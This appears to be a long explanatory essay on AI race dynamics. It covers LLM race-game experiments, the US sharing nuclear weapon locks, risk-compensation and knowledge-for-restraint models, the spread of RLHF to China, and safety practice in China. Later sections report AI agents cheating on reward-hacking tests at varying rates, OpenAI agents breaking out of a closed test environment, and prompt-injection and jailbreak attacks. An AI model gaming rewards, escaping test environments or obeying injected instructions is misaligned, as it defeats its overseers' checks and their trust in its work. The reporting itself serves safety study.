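GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but that average doesn't show how much people differ from one another. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the move sequences into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its average of 33 percent Unsafe choices implies that it also kept to Safe when the maximum risk was 60 percent. According to the payoff table, no pair of players who stick to one choice could do better. However, a model coordinates easily with its own copy, and people were playing against strangers, so part of the difference may come from the opponent.

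The best predictor of a player's next choice also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the companies for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. The models' choices are therefore better evidence of how they follow a prompt than of any settled preference for safety or speed.

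*GT-HarmBench* found similar differences among 15 models, again playing against copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus both cooperated in 98 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 percent. The average across all models was 47 percent, compared with 57 percent in stag hunts. Wording again affected the results. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less common in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken, where a clash is the worst result for both sides.

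It is also unclear how well the models in the race understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent.

### Races with three to five players

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in larger groups. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, although several formal models predict that danger rises steadily as competitors are added. This is a weak test of those predictions, because the payoffs also change with group size. In a five-player race, every company loses 0.2 points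 a round even if all choose Safe.

Being behind affected GPT-5-nano's choices but had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano's. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it led and 33 percent when it was last. When the executive was described as bold, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that those leading companies were ahead because they had often played Unsafe. Without a description, GPT-5.4-nano's rates for first and last place differed by only 3 percentage points.

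### From players to governments

Both 2026 experiments test the pressure of competition but not free riding. A company's Unsafe choices endanger only itself, and neither company can make a safety discovery that the other could use. The loser can even score higher than the winner. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chooses Safe once and then matches an always-Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind. In a nine-round race, that player scores 16.6 points, while the winner can expect 11.8. A government that lost an AI race would still be exposed to a shared catastrophe.

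The payoffs also favour racing, which real ones may not. A Safe player beaten by an Unsafe one gets 5.4 points, while a winner who avoids a setback gets 121.6. In the 2013 model's terms, that is an enmity of about 0.96, so losing is almost as bad as disaster. A disaster cost a player only two or three pounds, and people might be much more careful with more to lose. Players' indifference between risks of 60 and 90 percent is the result that small stakes could most easily explain.

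The finding about rivals' moves seems more likely to carry over to states, since people copy each other in many repeated games. If it does, visible restraint by one state would make restraint by the other more likely. But the players saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, while governments see far less of each other's AI programmes.

Governments also decide as groups, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) found this difference across 130 comparisons. It was larger when group members had to reach a joint decision and when the conflict of interest was severe, and both conditions apply to a race between great powers. The experiment may therefore understate how readily governments would race.

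Whether political leaders choose differently from ordinary people is less certain. A 2022 review by Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both leaders and the public and found that the two groups responded differently in only 19 of 162 cases. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the count but pointed out that few of the experiments had affected either group, which makes the similarity hard to interpret.

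Role-playing exercises come closer to the real setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the United States, China and AI companies. The companies usually raced each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally. Teams found it hard to agree to slow down, and deception was common even after they agreed. The losing side often turned to military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

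These are the recollections of three facilitators. The designers built the game around a race, so it can't show whether states would choose to start one. It is more informative about whether a team that gets ahead stays ahead. Stealing models or methods was among the most common moves, and teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time.

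## Nuclear weapon locks: when the United States shared safety technology with the Soviet Union

Players in these games cannot give a rival a safety method, but the United States did so in the early 1960s, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. The episode is rare evidence of whether a great power will share safety knowledge with its main enemy, and of what the enemy does with it.

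### What the locks did and why Washington shared them

By 1962 the United States had placed nuclear weapons across Europe, many of them for use by allied forces. In June of that year, President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons under NATO commands in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirements of American control, prevent American or allied troops from firing without permission in a crisis, or make a captured weapon useless to whoever took it. Wiesner expected the available equipment to stop a deranged person and deter disobedient troops, but not to defeat an organised group that had seized a weapon.

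The equipment was simple. Most aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would have an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset code. On other bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to finish by August 1964, but it took much longer. The computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) notes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

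The United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. A rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted, and either side might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this". Only a weapon's owner could install a lock on it, so the most the United States could do was share what it knew.

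*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) dates the sharing to between 1961 and 1963, when the United States had barely begun to install the locks. Some of the information was public. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the locks at an arms control symposium in Michigan in December 1962.

It is less clear how much the Soviet Union gained. According to Bellovin, the United States offered it the technology in 1971 and the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control of their weapons among the military, the KGB and a political officer. Both accounts can be true, since a government can learn about a lock in 1963 and refuse help building one in 1971. But they suggest that free safety knowledge doesn't spread by itself to everyone who could use it.

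Even a state that installs a control may not use it properly. By 1974 the United States had launch controls on its own long-range missiles, with the code set to 00000000. Bellovin explained in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that people who tell this story often confuse permissive action links with other control systems. Neither kind of system would work if everyone knew the code.

### Ideas and know-how

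The United States also shared nuclear safety technology with Britain and France, but it refused some other countries. Ding compared four cases, using archives and interviews with people involved.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
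| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Earlier explanations focused on the motives of the government offering help. A government that helps a nuclear state may appear to approve of its weapons, encourage others to build their own, or face criticism at home. Ding argues that the technology also matters. The basic idea of a lock is that a weapon should not work until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. An American official could explain this to a Soviet one in a sentence without revealing anything about either country's warheads.

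More advanced devices depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working together and find hard to write down. For example, one sensor keeps a warhead from arming unless it has been through a normal flight, so that a fall from a truck cannot set it off. To get such a sensor right, engineers need to know how that particular weapon flies. Wiesner had already recommended building future locks into each weapon's electronics, which would make the locks harder to discuss without discussing the weapon. Ding argues that scientists can help each other with such devices only after long cooperation, when they trust each other enough to teach the method while keeping related secrets.

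Russia fits this account well. American and Soviet scientists had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and from 1994 their laboratories worked together on warhead safety. China is a harder case. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that nuclear cooperation began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories also ran an exchange from 1994 to 1999. The exchange ended amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs, so politics could explain the refusal at least as well as a lack of contact could.

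Russia also differed from China and Pakistan in ways unrelated to the technology. It already had an arsenal to match the American one, so it had less to gain from American secrets, and Washington feared that thieves would get hold of Russian weapons after the Soviet collapse. Ding can show that contact between scientists affected the process, but with four cases, all with the United States as the potential giver, he cannot separate its effect from those of Russia's other advantages.

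If Ding is right, governments should build contacts before they need them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this lesson to AI and recommends that American and Chinese experts start meeting now, even if they share nothing technical. But strategic competition has derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

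### Objections to helping a rival

A government that helps a rival with safety may give away secrets. In the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s, scientists reduced this risk by agreeing in advance on what they could discuss and by sharing procedures and general techniques instead of designs. One argument for sharing despite the risk is that a capable rival will work out most of the secrets anyway. RAND agrees that this is partly true of Chinese AI researchers, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

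The other objection is that safety can make a rival bolder. American officials feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness, increasing the overall danger. That was a prediction, but something similar had happened in the United States. According to Bellovin, American generals at first resented the locks and doubted their reliability, but accepted them because locks allowed them to put small nuclear weapons near the front line without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

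### How a safer technology can lead to more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this effect, which they call risk compensation, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states compete for a decisive advantage. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the strongest version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Knowledge grows by chance, and a state that completely masters the technology can win without danger.

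The figures below illustrate risk compensation with one of the model's examples, in which the two states are level and neither has mastered the technology. The last column assumes that researchers then make the strongest version safer.

| Result of one attempt | Weaker version | Strongest version | Strongest version, made safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| Disaster for both states | 5% | 25% | 15% |
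| Nothing | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The state with the stronger version acts first, and its rival gets a turn only if nothing happens. If both use the same version, chance decides who goes first. After a round with no result, each state has a 25 percent chance of mastering the technology, which would end the race safely. Each state loses 100 in a disaster, and a state loses 30 if its rival wins. The next table shows a state's expected loss if neither state changes its choice during the race.

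| State's version, rival's version | Before the safety work | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, weaker | 22 | 22 |
| Strongest, weaker | 26 | 16 |
| Weaker, strongest | 47 | 40 |
| Strongest, strongest | 37 | 28 |

Before the safety work, a state whose rival uses the weaker version does best to use it too, since it expects to lose 22 instead of 26. The game is a stag hunt, in which two states that trust each other can both hold back and use the weaker version. The safety work turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Switching to the strongest version now reduces a state's expected loss from 22 to 16 if its rival holds back, and from 40 to 28 if its rival doesn't. Both states switch, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from 8.7 to 15.8 percent. Researchers would have to reduce the strongest version's risk to about 8 percent to make the race as safe as it was before their work.

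The effect disappears if the states were not holding back. Suppose the penalty for losing is 60 instead of 30. Both states then use the strongest version even when it has a 25 percent risk of disaster, and the same safety work lowers the total risk from 26 to 16 percent. The total risk falls by the same amount if the penalty is 30 but the states distrust each other and have already settled on the strongest version. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter enemies, which supports the decision to share safety technology with the Soviet Union.

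For AI, the worry applies mainly to uses that governments still avoid. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had not fielded because they feared mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade them that such weapons were safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or make a less powerful system safer so that states choose it instead. Where developers already release the most capable system they can build, a safety method can do little to make them less cautious.

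The model also qualifies the 2013 finding that close races are the most dangerous. A state that is behind but still has a chance may gamble on technology it barely understands. In one example, such a state runs an 11 percent risk of disaster when it deploys its best system. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1 percent. When enmity is high, helping this state catch up can make both sides safer. But if a state is so far behind that it has given up, the same help would bring it back into the race.

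### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could instead make its help conditional. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its research towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that would settle the contest. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race from then on.

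Both sides can gain from this. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a steady supply of useful technology without paying for the research. Accidents, which hurt both, become rarer because only one state is experimenting, and the laggard receives only methods that the leader has already tried.

Whether the pact holds depends on how far apart the two states are. The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which a state that researches makes a discovery in 40 percent of rounds and each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The chances of winning follow from those two figures.

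| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning an open race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | The laggard breaks the pact |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | The pact holds |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | The leader breaks the pact |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to join the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its discoveries and the income from them to itself. The pact is therefore possible only at a gap of two, when the leader still fears losing and the laggard would rather join than keep racing.

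This middle range exists only if a lot depends on the breakthrough. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refused to share at any distance because it no longer feared losing enough to do so. The everyday value of AI also matters. If it is low, a distant laggard drops out without a pact, and if it is very high, no pact works.

Paying the laggard money to stop its research can fail because the leader keeps pulling further ahead. Eventually the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. For some parameter values in the model, however, paying money works and sharing knowledge does not.

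The pact can sometimes survive without inspections. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are costly. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, and the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals instead. Neither version covers the case where both sides are unable to observe each other, which would be closer to the position of two secretive governments.

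Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply and advises them on safety. The first American and Soviet drafts did not include this exchange. The two superpowers added it after other states refused a ban with nothing in return. Some of those states could have built a bomb within a few years. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

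The treaty supports the model only in part. Alliances gave many states another reason to forgo nuclear weapons, and one historian whom Stafford and Trager cite denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade. Some studies have also found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, so this help can encourage proliferation. The bargain was between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The United States and the Soviet Union never made a similar bargain with each other, and they kept adding warheads until the late 1980s.

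A pact between the United States and China would be closer to a bargain than the sharing of nuclear locks was. China would have to accept that the United States would reach the breakthrough first, and in exchange the United States would have to give China knowledge that makes Chinese AI more capable. The locks did not make Soviet bombs more powerful.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The locks were easy to share because a lock and a warhead do different jobs. A 1962 bomb would explode with the same force if an engineer removed its lock. The lock also guards a passive object against people, whereas an alignment method has to change how the AI system itself behaves. This usually happens through the same training that makes the system useful, so it is much harder to share an alignment method without also sharing how to make the system useful.

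RAND gives several examples. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research into the inner workings of AI models, which aims to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. An army is also more likely to use a model that reliably follows instructions.

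Some AI precautions are more like locks. For example, a company could explain how it requires two people to approve any copying of a model without revealing how it trained the model. RAND considers non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, safer for cooperation. It also thinks the United States could learn from China about them. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

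These subjects resemble the part of the nuclear lock technology that could be explained in a sentence. They exclude alignment itself, which is the hardest technical problem. Developers have relied most on training with human feedback to align their models, but this method is also RAND's first example of a dual-use safety technology, because it can instil whatever values its user chooses.

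## Training on human feedback: what spread when an alignment method was published

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, rival AI laboratories, jointly published a method for training an AI system on people's judgments. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began as alignment research and became a standard part of making chatbots. Anyone could read the paper, including developers in China, so the method's history is a good test of whether everyone benefits from alignment work.

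### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn the highest possible score, or reward. A programmer can write a rule for scoring a video game, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful and honest answer. RLHF relies on people's choices instead. For a chatbot, it has three steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. People repeat this for thousands of questions.
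2. Developers train a second AI model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts which answers people will choose.
3. The chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, gives the formula that links choices to scores. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

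e^(*r*₁)/[e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)]

Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73 percent probability that the person will choose the first answer. If the person does, training widens the gap between the scores a little; if the person chooses the second, training narrows it by nearly three times as much, because the prediction was further off.

In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot's answers drift far from those it gave before. The reward model is unreliable on answers unlike the ones people compared, and a weak penalty lets training magnify people's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives a cautious, correct answer half the time and a confident, wrong one the other half. Because people often miss the error, they choose the wrong answer in 60 percent of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the best-scoring chatbot gives the wrong answer 60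 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so it gives the wrong answer 98 percent of the time.

This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

### From Atari games to Chinese chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour. The researchers wanted human oversight to take little enough time to be practical for advanced systems.

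OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text. In early 2022 they used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and said it had trained the chatbot in much the same way.

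Chinese developers followed within months. Baidu said in March 2023 that it had used human feedback to train its chatbot, Ernie Bot, and Alibaba described its use of RLHF in a report on its Qwen models later that year. Also in 2023, researchers at Peking University published a variant, Safe RLHF, in a paper equally available to American developers. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately so that one doesn't hide the other.

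Nobody in the United States had to decide to help China with RLHF, whereas American officials had to decide to help the Soviet Union with nuclear locks. Chinese companies also had a stronger reason to adopt RLHF than the Soviet Union had to adopt the locks, because RLHF improved their products.

Published capability research spreads in the same way. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a team at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing introduced deep residual networks in 2015. These made very deep neural networks much easier to train, and nearly all of today's language models use the idea. RLHF is therefore evidence that safety gains spread, but not that they spread more easily than other gains.

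### Did it make AI safer or speed up the race?

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in January 2023. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps helped by other AI systems, judge a system's actions by their likely consequences, and to train the system to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a system that only pretended to be aligned could do serious damage before anyone could stop it. He still thought the work had been worth doing, although he rejected the assumption that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

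Christiano also doubted that RLHF had done much to speed up the race. He thought it mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems.

A commenter on Christiano's post disputed this, and thought that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited RLHF with most of that effect.

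The comment exaggerates the effect of RLHF alone. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer model than GPT-3, and let the public use it free through a simple chat page. InstructGPT had been available to software developers since January 2022 without causing a similar rush. But Christiano's view is hard to reconcile with how people rated InstructGPT. A method that makes a small model more useful than one with over 100 times as many parameters has obvious commercial value, even if imitation accounted for part of the improvement.

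Another comment on the post argued that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have found this method or something equally good. If so, the safety researchers who worked on RLHF did little to speed up the race, but they also deserve little credit for making chatbots safer. They deserve more of both the credit and the blame if RLHF would otherwise have arrived years later.

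Milder critics accept that companies would have developed the method to sell products. They argue that safety researchers should therefore have left that work to the companies and studied the problems the method doesn't solve, such as systems that learn to please their judges instead of doing what the judges want. Defenders reply that RLHF gave researchers a working system in which to study those problems.

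RLHF may also have caused the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, in which a safer technology encourages riskier use. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta took down a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of complaints about false and offensive output. ChatGPT also made things up, but it refused many harmful requests and was polite enough for OpenAI to keep it online. RLHF probably helped the commercial race start earlier by making chatbots acceptable to the public.

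Whether that was worth it depends on how well the method works on more capable systems. Users can still "jailbreak" models trained with RLHF by wording requests carefully to get round their safeguards. People can reward honest answers only if they can recognise them, which becomes harder as models take on work that the people judging them don't understand.

### Why safety and capability work overlap

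Bucknall and colleagues use RLHF as their example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it improves a model's performance as well as its safety. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is less safe and less useful, so the same research can fix both problems.

The same training process also works when developers replace the reward model with an automatic check on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The system then learns to solve problems, whether or not people like its answers. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, this kind of training produced many of AI's gains in reasoning. It also encourages cheating, because a program can pass a test without doing the job.

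Safety tests can also improve capabilities, because testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. The technique is useful in safety tests, and developers of some reasoning models now build the instruction in.

This overlap gives a company a reason to pay for some safety research, but it also makes the company less willing to publish. Publishing protects everyone by making rivals' systems safer, but it also makes those systems more useful, so the company loses customers. In 2017 nobody was selling chatbots, so OpenAI and DeepMind lost very little by publishing RLHF, but a similar discovery today could be worth billions of dollars.

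A company gains little by paying for alignment research that customers don't notice, such as a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, because this research does little to increase sales. For the same reason, the company loses little by publishing the results.

### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks for rivals deciding what to work on together. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They assess four areas of research against these risks.

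| Area | Example | Main concern | Safer ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a rival hides a flaw in the checking tool | Develop tools in the open and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States promote standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
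| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to build harmful systems or tampers with it | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations | A joint test of a model's hacking ability | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance help the rival | Test for false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues find verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. A tool that confirms how much computing power a developer used needn't reveal how to train a better model, and a protocol for reporting incidents mostly organises existing knowledge. Cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations is harder, but they don't advise rivals to avoid it. They leave the benefits of cooperation for others to study, so a government can't use their ranking to determine which area would reduce danger the most.

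The four areas do not include methods for training models to behave well, so the paper offers little guidance on sharing a future method like RLHF. Such a method could do more for safety than a common form for reporting incidents, but it would probably also help a rival more.

Much of the exchange between the United States and China needs no government agreement. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and still held that position when they wrote. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

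### From papers to practice in China

Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that Chinese researchers were publishing 57 papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 (EconoTimes, *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026). An earlier Concordia report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 a month, though the group may have counted differently then.

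Companies' safety practices lag behind this research. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The research company SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

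The two counts are compatible, because a company that published results for one model out of fifty would still be among Concordia's five. SemiAnalysis's figure may also make practice look worse than it is, because it goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, and because companies may have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count can't show how far China is behind.

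One reason for the gap is that the papers and the models come from different organisations. Of the 28 main research groups that Concordia identified, 20 are at universities. A university can study how to test for dangerous abilities, but only a model's developer can delay its release if a test finds them.

Funding affects who does safety research in China. Nick Corvino, who has lived in Beijing, wrote in ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* that independent safety groups there have "basically no money", while Western donors, by his estimate, give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year. Chinese law requires foreign charities to register an office or work through an approved partner, and most domestic donations go to established causes such as health and education. The state and universities therefore fund most of the research. China's counterpart to the British and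 American AI safety institutes began as a network of people already employed at other institutions.

Chinese companies have started to do more safety work. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model. The document made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests of the most serious risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. Zhipu (Z.ai) reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and then released it in stages.

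Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Methods for testing models had been public for years, which suggests pressure on companies mattered more than new knowledge.

The type of risk also matters. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control were stagnating. Incentives may explain the difference, since a company is embarrassed as soon as its chatbot helps a criminal, but faces no scandal over a model's potential to resist control until the model actually resists.

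### How often AI agents cheat

American models vary widely in safety too. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The test gave each model 25 scenarios in which it could cheat. The table shows some of the results, from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

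| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

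Reward hacking is an old problem. Colville recalls in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that in 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause. Alibaba's Qwen team had concluded in June that developers can't simply patch the problem, because it inevitably follows from long training towards an imperfect goal.

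Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats about 15 times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, although Google can read the same published research as Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI may have unpublished methods, or Google may have put less work into fixing this fault.

Google did far better on another Gray Swan test, though with different models. This test measures how well agents resist prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results. Attackers succeeded against them less than 3 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for an open model from Nvidia.

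Cheating rates depend on the test. On CheatBench, a separate test by the Center for AI Safety, IT Brew reports cheating rates of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek models, and 78 percent for Grok. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Both tests show a large gap between the most careful developers and the rest, which matters most if safety precautions are a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is.

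Some remedies take almost no effort. CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. More reliable remedies require developers to find and close the loopholes in their training tasks, which takes time and skilled staff.

Public rankings could give developers a reason to pay for this. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". A customer choosing an agent to handle company accounts cares whether it cheats, so a good score may win sales. Rankings will do less to reduce risks that fall mainly on people who don't buy the product.

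### What developers keep to themselves

Some parts of RLHF spread much more easily than others. Anyone can use the formula for predicting people's choices for free, but collecting those choices costs money, because a developer has to either hire people to judge answers or copy the behaviour of a model that already has this training. Leading companies rarely publish the comparisons they have collected or the reward models trained on them.

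Major AI developers have disclosed less about their training data and the size of their models, and the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index has fallen from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's analysis of the 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field. This is only indirect evidence about safety research, since a company could hide its training data and still publish its safety methods. But outsiders who don't know how a company trained a model will find it harder to apply that company's methods or check its claims.

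Colville writes that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, and that many have no policy for whistleblowers. Z.ai used to publish a list of software weaknesses that GLM-5.3 had found, and said these were already public. It has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

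The United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure either. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently described several incidents involving their agents, but only voluntarily. Chinese developers' technical papers mention agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, and an outsider can't tell whether this never happened or went unreported.

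Some secrecy is reasonable. If a developer publishes its test questions, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being any safer. A full account of how a model helped someone plan a cyberattack could help other attackers.

Rivals can still learn from each other's tests. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's models. The tests included jailbreaking, false statements and scheming. Both companies tested only publicly available models, so neither had to show its rival an unreleased system.

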